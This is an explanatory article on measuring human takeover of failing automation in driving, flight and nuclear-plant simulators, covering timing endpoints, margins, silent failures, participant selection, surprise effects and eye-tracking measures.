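# Measuring human takeover and intervention in simulators before an automated system is deployed

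## What a takeover trial measures

In a takeover trial, a person supervises an automated system until it fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle, and experimenters record what the person does next. Most of these trials take place in simulators because the failures that matter are rare in real operation and dangerous to stage. The participants are usually pilots, drivers or nuclear control room crews. In a *takeover*, the person resumes control of a task that the automation was doing, such as steering. *Intervention* is broader and covers any action a person takes to correct, override or stop an automated system, including pressing an emergency stop without taking control afterwards.

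These trials are needed because designers often count on a person to step in when the automation fails. They assume, for example, that the pilot will disconnect the autopilot, the driver will brake, or the operator will open the valve by hand. Nuclear engineers say that the safety analysis "credits" the operator's action, meaning that they assume it will happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the human factors of a plant modification if it changes the crew's tasks or their timing in a way that could matter for safety. Its example is a plant that replaces an automatic action with a manual one. Before making that change, the plant needs evidence that a real crew can do the job. A written procedure is not enough, because a correct procedure can still take too long to carry out.

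### From cue to recovery

After a failure, a cue has to appear, such as a tone, a message, a moving needle or a car drifting towards the verge. The person has to look at it, notice it, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. The system then has to return to a stable, safe condition, which is called *recovery*. If any of these steps fails, the human backup fails.

A simulator records the two ends of this chain very well. The software that produces the cue also logs when it appears, the position of every control, and the state of the simulated aircraft, car or plant. But the operator may not be able to see a cue that was logged. *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit equipment, gives the example of a traffic-avoidance display that sits behind the thrust levers in their normal position. The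 log would show that the display was working, but not that the levers blocked the pilot's view of it.

Trials record less about the middle steps of a takeover, such as noticing a warning. An eye tracker shows when a person's eyes come to rest on the warning (a *fixation*), but people can look at a warning without taking it in. Analysts therefore infer noticing from a change in behaviour just afterwards, such as a call to the other pilot or a hand moving towards a switch.

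*Diagnosis*, working out which fault explains the cues well enough to choose the right action, is the hardest part of a takeover to observe. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews 71 papers on cars that let the driver stop watching the road until the car asks for help. It lists ten time measures, each ending at an eye movement, a body movement, a control input or a finished manoeuvre. None ends when the driver understands the problem, because no instrument can detect that moment.

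In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite two earlier studies in which the time drivers took to become physically ready to drive barely changed from one takeover scenario to another. They suggest that the movement is closer to a reflex. If they are right, a quick return of the hands to the wheel is weak evidence that the driver has diagnosed the situation and knows what to do.

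The person's choice of action is better evidence, provided that the scenario makes the choice informative. For example, two hypothetical faults might raise the same alarm in a control room, but one calls for closing a valve and the other for leaving it open. A crew that responds correctly to both has probably told the faults apart, although a crew that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time. If every fault in the trial calls for the same response, evaluators cannot tell from the log whether the crew understood the fault or acted out of habit.

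An observer cannot see a decision being made either, and some definitions combine deciding with the evaluation that precedes it. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), written for staff who judge whether plants may rely on manual actions after a fire, defines diagnosis time as the time operators need to evaluate the data and decide to act. This is a sensible compromise, because an observer with a stopwatch cannot time the two steps separately.

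### Time available, time required and margin

A correct intervention still fails if it comes too late, so every trial result needs a deadline for comparison. The *time available* runs from the first usable cue to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. The *time required* is how long a person needs to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide on an effective action and complete it. The *margin* is the time available minus the time required.

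Evaluators measure the time required by timing people as they do the task. The time available depends mostly on physics, such as how fast the water level falls or how far away the obstacle is. NRC puts both on one timeline for a plant fire. Timing starts at T0, the first indication of a fire. The crew finishes its diagnosis at T1 and its manual actions at T2, and a timed demonstration supplies both values. T3 is the end of the time available, which analysts calculate using the least favourable reasonable assumptions. The plant passes if T2 plus a time margin is no later than T3. The diagram also shows a period of early fire growth before T0, "perhaps undetected", when the situation is getting worse but timing has not started.

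The added margin allows for conditions that a demonstration doesn't reproduce, such as a smoke-filled switchgear room, and for crews slower than the one that took part. In NRC's example, a crew completes a set of actions in less than 15 minutes, and the plant would still avoid damage if they took 30, which is a margin of 100 per cent. The agency adds that this factor of two is not a universal rule. It also distinguishes a *feasible* action from a *reliable* one. A crew that succeeds within the available time in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. Before a plant can rely on the action, different crews need to succeed repeatedly under somewhat varying conditions.

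For US nuclear plants, the American Nuclear Society standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) gives methods for calculating and validating the time requirements of manual actions that have a deadline.

### One takeover, timed several ways

All of these intervals depend on where the clock starts and stops, and people often leave that out. In January 2008 a reviewer wrote "Less than 30 minutes from what?" on a paper about manual operator actions, now in the NRC's files. The reviewer wanted to know whether the time ran from the start of the event or from its detection.

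The following timeline is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A car drives itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) while the driver reads on a tablet. A lorry has stopped in the lane 360 metres ahead.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The forward sensor fails; the car holds its lane and speed but cannot detect the lorry |
| 1.0 s | An amber sensor light comes on in the instrument panel |
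| 3.0 s | Takeover request: a tone and a message ask the driver to resume control |
| 3.5 s | The driver's gaze leaves the tablet |
| 4.1 s | First fixation on the road ahead |
| 4.8 s | Hands on the steering wheel |
| 5.2 s | The driver switches the automation off |
| 5.9 s | The steering wheel passes 2 degrees |
| 6.7 s | The driver has turned the wheel far enough to clear the lorry |
| 9.9 s | The car is in the next lane |
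| 10.5 s | Last moment at which steering could still have cleared the lorry |
| 12.0 s | The car would have reached the lorry |
| 13.0 s | The car runs steadily in its new lane (recovery) |

The same response by this driver gives different takeover times, depending on which events start and end the measurement. After the takeover request, the driver took 1.8 seconds to put hands on the wheel, 2.2 seconds to switch off the automation, and 2.9 seconds to reach 2 degrees of steering. Measured from the sensor failure instead, the time to reach 2 degrees of steering was 5.9 seconds.

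Published studies differ in this way. Cao and colleagues found that researchers agreed to start timing at the takeover request but disagreed about when to stop. Of the 71 papers, 30 timed the driver until the automation went off, 25 until the first manoeuvre, and 14 until the driver put a hand on the wheel or a foot on the pedal (some papers used more than one measure). Even among papers that used the first manoeuvre, the steering angle that counted as one ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the international definition, which ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take that to mean physical readiness, and others the first conscious input. A takeover time reported without both endpoints is therefore nearly useless for comparison.

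The margin in the constructed case is the same whether it is measured from the amber light or from the request, as long as the time available and the time needed both start at the same cue. If the light counts as the first usable cue, the driver had 9.5 seconds (from 1.0 to 10.5) and needed 5.7 (from 1.0 to 6.7), which leaves a margin of 3.8 seconds. If the light was too dim to count, the request is the first usable cue. The driver then had 7.5 seconds and needed 3.7, so the margin is again 3.8. The main risk is mixing figures from different reports. An analyst who subtracts the 2.9-second takeover time in one report from the 9.5 seconds in another gets a margin of 6.6 seconds, which is 2.8 seconds too long.

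The usual term in driving research for the time available, *time budget*, can be similarly misleading. Liang and colleagues describe it as takeover time plus a buffer, and count it from the request until the car, at its present speed, would reach the limit of what the system can handle. Here that would be 9.0 seconds, with 2.9 seconds of takeover time and a 6.1-second buffer. The buffer looks much more comfortable than the 3.8-second margin because it also includes the rest of the steering action (0.8 seconds) and the final 1.5 seconds, when nothing the driver did could have helped.

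Takeover times also vary between drivers. Liang and colleagues report that they typically have a long tail on the slow side, so a deadline that suits the average driver will be too short for a fair number of others.

### Planned handovers, alerted failures and silent failures

In a *planned handover*, the automation is working normally and prompts the person to resume control well ahead of time, for example when a car is approaching its motorway exit. In an *alerted failure*, the automation detects that something has gone wrong and issues a warning or takeover request. In a *silent failure*, the automation goes wrong and gives no alert, often because the fault has also disabled whatever would have detected it. The person has to notice the problem from the machine's behaviour or from the world outside.

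Standards for driving experiments make some of these distinctions. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (ISO, 2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, covers transitions started by the system or by the human, and treats takeover in non-critical transitions separately from takeover at the system's limits. Silent failures don't fit this scheme well, and the usual measure suits them even less. Takeover time is usually measured from the takeover request, so it is undefined if there was no request. In that case, timing has to start at the failure or at the first usable cue.

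In the constructed case, without the amber light and the request, the first usable cue is the lorry itself. If a driver can tell that it is stationary from 150 metres, a distance the car reaches at 7.0 seconds, the time available falls to 3.5 seconds. The same driver needed 3.7 seconds after a loud tone, so would be too late even if the sight of the lorry worked as fast as the tone, which it would not for someone looking at a tablet. A driver who was already watching the road might respond in time, so a good result on alerted failures cannot replace a trial of silent ones.

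Nuclear guidance makes a related distinction between *preventive* and *reactive* manual actions after a fire alarm. For preventive actions, the fire is the only cue the crew needs, and the procedure lists what to do. For reactive actions, the crew must first detect that a particular valve or pump has malfunctioned and then work out the right response. NRC notes that the fire could trigger such a fault at any time, including while the crew is still locating the fire, and asks analysts to assume that the fault occurs when it would leave the crew the least time.

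### Where the recordings come from

A *part-task simulator* reproduces one system or a few related ones, for example an autopilot panel and two displays on a bench. It is cheap and suits narrow questions, such as whether pilots can read a new warning. Its weakness is that it leaves out the other systems and tasks. The FAA observes that as cockpit systems become more integrated, part-task work may become less useful for showing compliance, even as it becomes more useful to engineers. A takeover depends heavily on what else demands the person's attention, and a bench simulator includes very few of those demands.

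A *full-scope simulator* reproduces the whole cockpit or control room and the behaviour of the machine behind it, so the complete chain can run there. For fire demonstrations, the NRC wants the plant's training simulator to show the expected pattern of indications, so that the crew has to diagnose the problem from the instruments while someone times each part of the diagnosis and response. Analysts have to estimate how anything the simulator cannot reproduce would affect the time. *Fidelity* is how closely a simulator reproduces the displays, behaviour, motion and working conditions of the real system. It need not be high in every respect, and the FAA ties it to the question under study. A trial of alarm wording can do without motion, for example, though a trial of stall recovery probably needs it.

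A team can choose the size of the simulator and the length of the exercise separately. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (General Aviation Manufacturers Association, 2025) distinguishes full-mission, part-mission and part-task scenarios, and a team can run any of them in a full cockpit simulator. Short scenarios let the team present more failures per day, while long ones give the crew time to settle into the routine that a real failure would interrupt.

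Track and flight tests use the real machine, so the motion and the danger are both real, and the danger limits which scenarios researchers can stage. ISO lists restricted roadways and public roads, along with driving simulators, as settings for human factors assessment. The FAA calls in-flight testing the most realistic environment but the one with the least control over conditions.

Recorded training sessions are another source of data. Airline and control room crews regularly return to the simulator for training, so the recordings can cover many more crews than a special trial could. But instructors choose the failures to suit the training, and the crews arrive expecting something to go wrong.

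### Development evaluations and certification tests

Aviation regulators distinguish between an *evaluation* and a *test*. In the FAA's usage, the applicant (the company seeking approval) or its agent conducts an evaluation and reports it to the agency. The displays and controls need not match the final design, and the certification official is generally absent. A test requires a *conforming* product, meaning one that officials have verified against the type's design data, and the FAA describes it as an assessment with its certifying official present. Either can take place on a bench, in a laboratory, in a simulator or in an aircraft.

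Takeover results are sensitive to whether the tested system conforms to the production system. Suppose that the timeline above came from a prototype, and that the production software checks the sensor for two seconds longer before it issues the takeover request. The driver's responses all come two seconds later, and the margin drops from 3.8 seconds to 1.8, so the evaluation was accurate for the prototype but not for the car that will be sold.

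Evaluations have the advantage of coming early. GAMA's guidance grew out of recommendations made after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. It urges manufacturers to bring in representative pilots during development, while the design can still change without great expense. GAMA notes that a late evaluation can also help to show compliance, and the FAA may agree during planning to give a particular evaluation "certification credit", which makes it part of the formal case for certification.

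In either setting, the applicant may assume that the flight crew is trained and checked in using the equipment. The result therefore measures the design as used by people with that training. The FAA's guidance on the equipment does not cover the training itself.

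## Choosing the failures, the participants and the briefing

Designers of a takeover trial start from an assumption about what people will do when the automation fails. "The crew will cope with a loss of airspeed data" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who has to notice the loss, what they have to do or how soon. A testable version might be: "If every airspeed reading becomes false during the climb and no alert sounds, the pilot flying will level the aircraft within 30 seconds of the fault." The 30-second limit is invented for this example, and a real team would derive it from the time available.

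Airliner manufacturers do much of this work to comply with rule 25.1302, which has the same number in the United States and Europe. The rule requires a cockpit to give the crew the information and controls they need in a usable form, and to help them manage the errors that even well-trained crews make. The FAA guidance on cockpit equipment described earlier explains how to comply. But regulators applied the rule differently, so the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities agreed on common guidance through a joint body, the Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft. They opened the item, CATA (2018), in April 2018 and signed it in 2022.

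The guidance sets out a *scenario-based* method. Several crews fly realistic scenarios while observers look for differences between what the designers expected a crew to do and what the crew does. The test plan must make clear how each scenario relates to its objective. In CATA's example, one display shows weather out to 300 nautical miles and another only to 100. The predicted error is that the mismatch confuses the crew, so the objective is to test whether pilots interpret the weather correctly. Designers must use dry runs to check that the scenarios are operationally realistic, then finalise them before the trial begins. Fixing them in advance stops a team from making a scenario easier after the first crews struggle with it.

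### Simulating the fault and all its cues

The team then chooses a fault, which should be a cause rather than a symptom, because the same symptom can make very different demands on a pilot depending on its cause. For example, an aircraft works out its airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air in small forward-facing tubes, called pitot tubes, and ice in these tubes can make the airspeed display wrong. If one tube ices over, its reading differs from the others, and the aircraft's computers can detect the disagreement and alert the crew. If all the tubes block together, the readings may be wrong but still agree, so the crew has to notice that the airspeed doesn't fit the aircraft's pitch and thrust.

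Once the team has chosen the cause, the simulator has to reproduce everything that would follow from it, including misleading alerts and any disconnection of the autopilot. An omission can bias the result by making the crew's job harder than it would be in service, if a helpful cue is missing, or easier, if distracting alarms are missing. Boeing made the job easier in its 737 MAX tests by leaving out the accompanying alerts. Putting the fault into the simulator's model of the aircraft systems is usually safer than having an instructor trigger each alert by hand, although the model may also be incomplete. Engineers can use a dry run to compare the simulated cues with the effects listed in their safety analysis.

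CATA accepts test equipment that differs from the final design if the applicant knows and tracks the differences and can show that they do not affect the results. For example, to check whether pilots can reach a control, the team needs accurate cockpit geometry but not conforming electronics. To test the silent airspeed failure, it would need conforming electronics rather than accurate geometry, because the pilot has to diagnose the instruments' behaviour.

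No team can test every fault. One way to choose is to sort faults by how likely they are to occur in service and how often crews practise them. Rare faults that crews seldom practise are particularly informative about the interface, because the pilot has no memorised drill to rely on.

Another way to choose failures is to ask pilots what has surprised them. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 50 US airline pilots for about an hour each in a University of Central Florida project for the FAA, reported in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*. The surprising events that pilots described most often were failures of aircraft systems such as engines, hydraulics and landing gear, followed by environmental events such as icing and wake turbulence, and then the behaviour of crew members or passengers. The researchers suggest building simulator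 scenarios around these events.

The list is a sensible starting point, but it probably underrepresents silent failures, since pilots cannot recall a failure that nobody noticed. The pilots generally said they handled unexpected events well, but Cruit and colleagues caution that these are interview answers, not measured performance.

### Which pilots should fly

GAMA's December 2025 paper gives the most detailed aviation guidance on selecting participants, as non-binding best practice. It recommends three to five flight crews for a certification test and suggests using more than three when a design is especially novel, complex or integrated with other systems. CATA recommends the same range and rejects single-crew assessments because individuals vary too much. Even five crews are too few to estimate how often crews in service would fail, though they may well expose a confusing display. Both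 documents let the regulator's own crew count towards the total, so a manufacturer could meet the minimum with only two crews from outside the regulator.

For certification tests, GAMA's first choice is operational pilots, also called line pilots, who fly for airlines and other operators. Its next choices, in order, are the manufacturer's customer support pilots, production test pilots who have been line pilots, other production test pilots, and developmental test pilots, who work on new designs. GAMA reverses the order for early engineering evaluations because developmental test pilots are good at finding problems in an unfinished system. Line pilots move up the list again if an early evaluation is meant to check assumptions about users.

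A simulator experiment in Shanghai shows how much the choice of participants can matter. In *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared eight test pilots with eight airline pilots in an Airbus A320 full flight simulator. All 16 had been A320 captains, and each flew three abnormal scenarios.

| Scenario | Clock starts | Clock stops | Test pilots, mean | Airline pilots, mean |
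|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear after take-off | Flashing and spoken warning | Throttle at maximum | 3.96 s | 4.05 s |
| Jammed stabiliser trim on approach | Fault message | Trim control pressed | 5.54 s | 4.86 s |
| Blocked pitot tubes in the climb, no alert | Blockage | Aircraft levelled | 23.38 s | 42.63 s |

The reaction times of the test pilots and airline pilots did not differ statistically significantly in the two scenarios with an alert. In the silent failure, the airline pilots took 19 seconds longer, or 1.8 times as long. The average test pilot would meet the hypothetical 30-second assumption, but the average airline pilot would not. A manufacturer that tested only its own test pilots might therefore get realistic reaction times for failures with an alert but times that are much too short for silent failures.

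The experiment cannot show why the test pilots were faster. Zheng and colleagues point to the test pilots' routine exposure to unstable aircraft and unusual conditions, but these pilots also had more flying experience, an average of 10,682 hours against 7,252 for the other group. The times for the silent failure are not directly comparable with those for the other failures, because timing started at the blockage, possibly before any reading looked wrong, and stopped only when the pilot had levelled the aircraft. The two groups can still be compared on the silent failure because both were timed the same way. Three of the eight test pilots came from China's civil aviation regulator, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a regulator's crew as typical users.

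GAMA recommends including some line pilots who are close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and, where practical, others with more than 3,000 hours, as well as a mix of captains and first officers. It also recommends drawing both members of a crew from the same operator, because pilots with different company procedures might interfere with each other for reasons unrelated to the design. Other characteristics matter only for some questions. For example, language and cultural background affect how people read a label, and height affects whether they can reach a switch.

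GAMA excludes developmental test pilots from taking part if they worked on the design or helped to prepare the scenarios and test plan. A regulator's pilot may stand in for a line pilot only if that pilot had no part in developing or checking the scenarios. CATA adds that nobody should ask the crews for their opinion of the scenarios beforehand, because that would reveal what was coming.

If the question concerns only one pilot's response, the other seat can go to a *confederate*, a pilot who knows the script and flies with every participant. In the airspeed example, the confederate might be busy with a chart when the readings go wrong, so the participant has to notice alone. GAMA still calls for three to five participants in such a trial and says the manufacturer should get the regulator's approval. Using a confederate makes the runs more alike, but the result then applies to one pilot,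 not a crew. In service, the other pilot might notice the problem first or argue for the wrong diagnosis.

Taking part also poses some risk to line pilots. GAMA warns that repeated demanding failures can tire them and damage their confidence. They might also use a response learned in the trial when flying their own aircraft, where it could be wrong.

### Training without giving the failure away

GAMA and CATA both want the manufacturer to train participants well enough to rule out, as far as possible, lack of training as the cause of any difficulty with the design. CATA also wants crews to receive the draft flight manual, procedures and checklists early enough to prepare.

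Training can also reveal which failure the trial will test. GAMA warns that crews may expect a failure if instructors overemphasise its alert. To avoid this in the airspeed example, an instructor could teach the unreliable-airspeed procedure as one of a dozen and give each about the same time. Participants would still have practised it more recently than many pilots in service, so the trial may overstate how well those pilots would remember it.

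According to CATA, the briefing should cover the schedule, who will be in the simulator and what is expected of the crew. Crews should understand that the trial assesses the flight deck, not their flying. The manufacturer's own pilots should also be instructed to behave as ordinary line pilots would, not as the experts they usually are during development. The briefing should not include details of the failures and events. Once the session starts, observers should not intervene, and the crew should wear headsets and hear realistic air traffic control.

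Withholding the details of a failure does not stop participants from expecting one. Before the test, Zheng and colleagues told their pilots to use the alarms, the displays and the operating manual to deal with unexpected events. The airline pilots' average of 42.63 seconds therefore came from people who had reason to watch for problems.

### Why surprise changes the result

An event can be rare without being unexpected. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), another report from the Central Florida project, defines an unexpected event as one that conflicts with what a person expects, given how often it usually happens and the information available at the time. The absence of an expected event also counts. The report classifies events separately by severity, frequency and expectedness. An engine failure, for example,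 is a rare emergency in service, but a pilot who arrives for a simulator check may be expecting one.

*Surprise* is the reaction to such a conflict. It differs from *startle*, which is a reflex response to a sudden, intense stimulus and lasts from milliseconds to a few seconds. In Hancock and colleagues' examples, a pilot who winces when the windscreen cracks is startled. A distracted pilot is surprised when the aircraft stalls on autopilot because it has too little thrust to hold its altitude. The pilot discovers the loss of speed suddenly, even if it was gradual.

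A loud bang in the simulator is a poor substitute for a situation the pilot has misunderstood. In *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction*, a paper on incident and accident reports, Talone, Rivera and colleagues cite their own earlier evidence that startle may harm flight-deck performance less than surprise does. They suggest that when performance suffers after a startle, simultaneous surprise or distraction is the likely cause.

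Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested the effect of expectation in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The participants were 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator, according to a news release about the work, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The researchers presented abnormal events that airline pilots routinely practise, sometimes in the familiar way and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much like one another when the events were presented in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same kinds of event came unexpectedly.

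The pilots knew the procedures in both conditions, so a lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots had memorised responses tied to the way they practised them, and recommended more practice in recognising an event and choosing the response. In a familiar exercise, pilots can infer much of this from the setting. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail needs only to carry out the drill, so the trial measures how long the action takes but leaves out most of the noticing and diagnosis.

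Accident investigations point to the same problem outside the simulator. Kinney (2018) notes reports of pilots responding incorrectly to failures they were well trained to handle, including engine failures. Kinney's master's thesis at the University of Otago compares responses to expected and unexpected flight events.

To stage an unexpected event, a team can work with both parts of the definition used by Hancock and colleagues. It can make participants expect failures less often by including long stretches of normal flight and some whole flights without a failure. It can also arrange the context to suggest a different problem. In the airspeed example, a storm near the destination might lead the crew to prepare for a diversion, so the early climb seems routine. Or the team can leave out something the crew relies on, such as a routine call from the other pilot. *Human-in-the-Loop Method to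 Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses*, a companion volume by Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), is a primer on such experiments, with criteria for selecting scenarios, candidate examples and a method for assessing the pilots' behaviour.

### One or two surprises per participant

Surprise is hard to repeat. After one silent airspeed failure, a pilot will watch the airspeed closely for the rest of the day and will probably distrust the other instruments too. In practice, each participant can give one properly surprised response, or perhaps two if the second event is very different from the first. Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen of 40 two-pilot crews, with one low-altitude and one high-altitude scenario. A team with two such events can alternate their order between crews and analyse each crew's first event separately.

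The cleanest design gives each participant one critical event, but it is expensive because a whole session with a pilot and a full flight simulator may yield only one response time. Decoy events, such as a runway change, a sick passenger or a failed cabin light, make better use of the session and help to conceal its purpose by giving participants other minor problems to deal with. Too many decoys will backfire, because a pilot who has had three odd things happen in an hour will expect more.

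The limit also affects comparisons between designs. Suppose a manufacturer has 24 pilots and wants to know whether they respond faster to a new airspeed warning than to the existing display. If every pilot tries both, each will be forewarned the second time. Alternating the order spreads this effect equally across the two designs, but half the responses to each will still come from forewarned pilots. If the new warning mainly helps pilots who are surprised, the average will understate its benefit.

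The alternative is a *between-group comparison*, with 12 pilots assigned at random to each design. Every response then comes from a pilot who has not yet seen the failure, but differences between pilots no longer cancel out. In the Shanghai experiment, the airline pilots' times for the silent failure had a standard deviation of 6.89 seconds. With that much variation and 12 pilots in each group, a difference in means of less than about 6 seconds could easily be due to chance.

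Certification tests are especially prone to this problem because a small number of crews may each have to fly several failure scenarios, and they will be on their guard in the later ones. A partial remedy is to put the most important silent failure first for every crew. That would spoil a comparison between scenarios, but the purpose of a certification test is usually to determine whether the response to each failure is acceptable, which doesn't require ranking them.

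Pilots who work for the same airline may also tell one another about the scenarios. The team can ask participants to keep them confidential, and can check whether later participants respond faster than earlier ones, which could mean they knew what to expect. After the session, it can ask each pilot whether they had guessed what would happen, and when. The team should decide before the trial how it will treat runs in which the pilot had guessed. Otherwise it could drop the inconvenient ones after seeing the response times.

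## Recording gaze and scanning

A log of control inputs cannot show why the airline pilots in the Shanghai experiment took so long to respond to the silent airspeed failure. Some may not have looked at the airspeed for half a minute, while others may have looked at once and seen nothing odd. A design team needs to know which happened, because the first problem calls for a display that attracts attention and the second for one that is easier to interpret. An eye tracker is good at showing that a pilot didn't look, but much worse at showing how a pilot who did look interpreted the reading.

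### From the eye to an area of interest

Most eye trackers shine near-infrared light at the eye and film the reflections on its surface. Software converts the positions of the pupil and the reflections into a gaze direction. The tracker can be mounted in front of the person or built into glasses, which usually have a second camera that films the scene ahead.

Eyes differ, so eye-tracking software needs a *calibration* for each person. The person looks at a series of known points, and the software matches eye positions to gaze directions. A second pass over the points, called *validation*, measures the remaining error as an angle. In *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty*, Ayala, Kearns and colleagues (2024) tracked 24 pilots with fewer than 300 flying hours in a light-aircraft simulator. They repeated a nine-point calibration and validation before every landing and kept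 the average error below 2 degrees.

Software then groups the tracker's gaze samples into fixations. Between fixations the eye makes a jump called a *saccade*, during which the brain takes in very little. Ayala and colleagues detected saccades from the speed of the eye, using a higher threshold where the recording was noisy. They averaged the samples within each fixation to find where the pilot was looking. Analysts usually also require a fixation to last at least 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Investigation of Pilots' Visual Entropy and Eye Fixations for Simulated Flights* (Naeeri, Kang and Palma Fraga, 2022). A tracker that takes 30 samples a second gets only three samples in 100 milliseconds, so it measures brief fixations poorly.

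Next, the analyst marks areas of interest and assigns each fixation to one of them. Ayala and colleagues marked seven instruments and three windows, and discarded the fixations that fell elsewhere (less than 4 per cent). An unbroken run of fixations in one area is a *dwell*, or glance.

How finely the analyst divides the scene limits what the results can show. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA by Sarter (2024), gives the example of the primary flight display, which shows attitude (pitch and bank), airspeed and altitude. An analyst can treat this display as one area or several. If it is one area, a pilot who stares at the attitude and ignores the airspeed gets the same score as a pilot who checks both.

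The last step is to put the gaze recording and the simulator log on the same clock. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a pilot looked at a display before or after a warning appeared on it. A simple method is to flash a light in view of the scene camera and have the simulator log the flash. A second flash at the end of the run shows whether the two clocks ran at the same speed. If one gains one part in 10,000 on the other, they will be 0.36 seconds apart after an hour.

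Such a clock error matters when the response takes only about a second. In the constructed motorway case, the driver first fixated the road 1.1 seconds after the takeover request. The analyst would calculate 1.5 seconds if the tracker's clock were 0.4 seconds ahead of the car's, and 0.7 seconds if it were 0.4 seconds behind.

### How the recording goes wrong

Calibration can drift during a session, for example because the eye-tracking glasses slip down the nose. Drift matters most where displays are small and close together. Suppose a strip of text 1.5 centimetres high sits directly above the attitude indicator, 75 centimetres from the pilot's eyes. If the recorded gaze shifts down by 2 degrees, every point lands 2.6 centimetres too low, and every look at the text is recorded as a look at the attitude indicator. Recording more data doesn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction.

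Researchers usually guard against drift by checking the calibration often. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, checked it between scenarios of about 12 minutes each and recalibrated if necessary. Two experimenters then checked it again in the recordings and corrected any offset before coding the data. Naeeri and colleagues describe a calibration at the start of a session in which pilots flew for four hours without a break. They were studying the effects of fatigue, and any drift over those hours could be mistaken for a change in scanning.

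Trackers also lose samples when the person blinks, looks far down or puts a hand in the way. Ayala and colleagues dropped trials that had lost more than 30 per cent of the signal, about 4 per cent of all trials. A trial can stay under this limit and still be biased, because the losses may occur mostly when the person looks at one area. For example, if a pilot spends 10 seconds out of 100 looking down at the centre console, and drooping eyelids hide the pupil for half of that time, the tracker records 95 seconds of gaze, with only 5 on the console. The console's measured share is then 5.3 per cent instead of 10.

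Sometimes a participant's whole recording is unusable. Jarvis had to reject the data of two captains out of 34 pilots. Losing two pilots from a certification test with three crews would remove a third of the pilots.

Head movement causes a different problem for each type of tracker. A fixed tracker can lose the eyes when the person turns away. Eye-tracking glasses move with the head, so the instrument panel shifts in the scene video, and a person or software has to identify which instrument was under the gaze point in each frame. Ayala and colleagues played the recordings back slowly with the gaze drawn over the video, which is tedious but catches many mistakes.

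### Measures of where and when people look

*Time to first fixation* is the time between an event and a person's first fixation on the relevant area. It is undefined if the person never looks, and leaving those cases out makes a display seem better at attracting attention than it is. In a study that Sarter reviews, Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded where 12 professional pilots looked in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays. The automation changed mode 418 times. The pilots looked at the indication of the change within 10 seconds in 47 per cent of cases, after 10 to 20 seconds in another 13 per cent, and never in the remaining 40 per cent. An average time to first fixation would have left out that 40 per cent.

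*Dwell share*, the most common measure in aviation, is the proportion of time spent looking at an area. Sarter divides the time on that area by the total time on all areas of interest, whereas Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, divide it by the total time on the task. If a pilot spends 80 seconds of a 100-second task looking at areas of interest, including 30 seconds on the airspeed, the dwell share for airspeed is 37.5 per cent by Sarter's definition and 30 per cent by Mumaw and Billman's.

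Dwell share also doesn't measure timing. A pilot who looks at the airspeed for one second in every ten has a share of 10 per cent, and so does one who looks at it for ten seconds and then ignores it for 90. The *revisit interval*, the time between leaving an area and fixating on it again, distinguishes the two pilots. Mumaw and Billman call it "AoI neglect latency" and connect it to accidents such as the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, in which the crew lost awareness of their falling airspeed on approach.

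A long interval is more dangerous when both pilots neglect the same thing. In a 2013 simulator study of 11 Boeing 777 and Airbus A330 crews by the French accident investigation bureau, one pilot concentrated on capturing the target altitude for 22 seconds while the aircraft strayed sideways from its path. The other pilot was busy with the flaps and did not notice the deviation either.

A *transition matrix* records the order of looking. Each row stands for the area the eyes leave, each column for the area they go to next, and each cell gives the proportion of departures from the row's area that went to the column's area. Suppose one pilot always looks from attitude to airspeed to altitude and back to attitude, while another looks from each instrument to either of the other two equally often. If every dwell lasts the same time, the two pilots have identical dwell shares, but the first pilot's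 matrix has a single 1 in each row and the second's has two values of 0.5.

### Gaze entropy

*Gaze entropy* reduces a whole pattern to one number. When calculated from dwell shares, it measures how evenly a person spreads their gaze:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of one area, and the sum over all areas is in bits. In a made-up example with three areas, one person has dwell shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The terms are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46, which add up to about 1.49 bits. A second person with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.26, 0.33 and 0.33, or about 0.92 bits. The maximum for three areas is 1.58 bits, when each gets a third of the time.

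Neither value shows whether the person looked at the right thing, because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares, not which area each belongs to. The second person scores 0.92 bits whether the 0.8 belongs to a failing airspeed indicator or to a paper chart. During a silent airspeed failure, that person might be monitoring very well in the first case and very badly in the second. The more even scan isn't necessarily better, since the area that mattered may have received a share of only 0.2.

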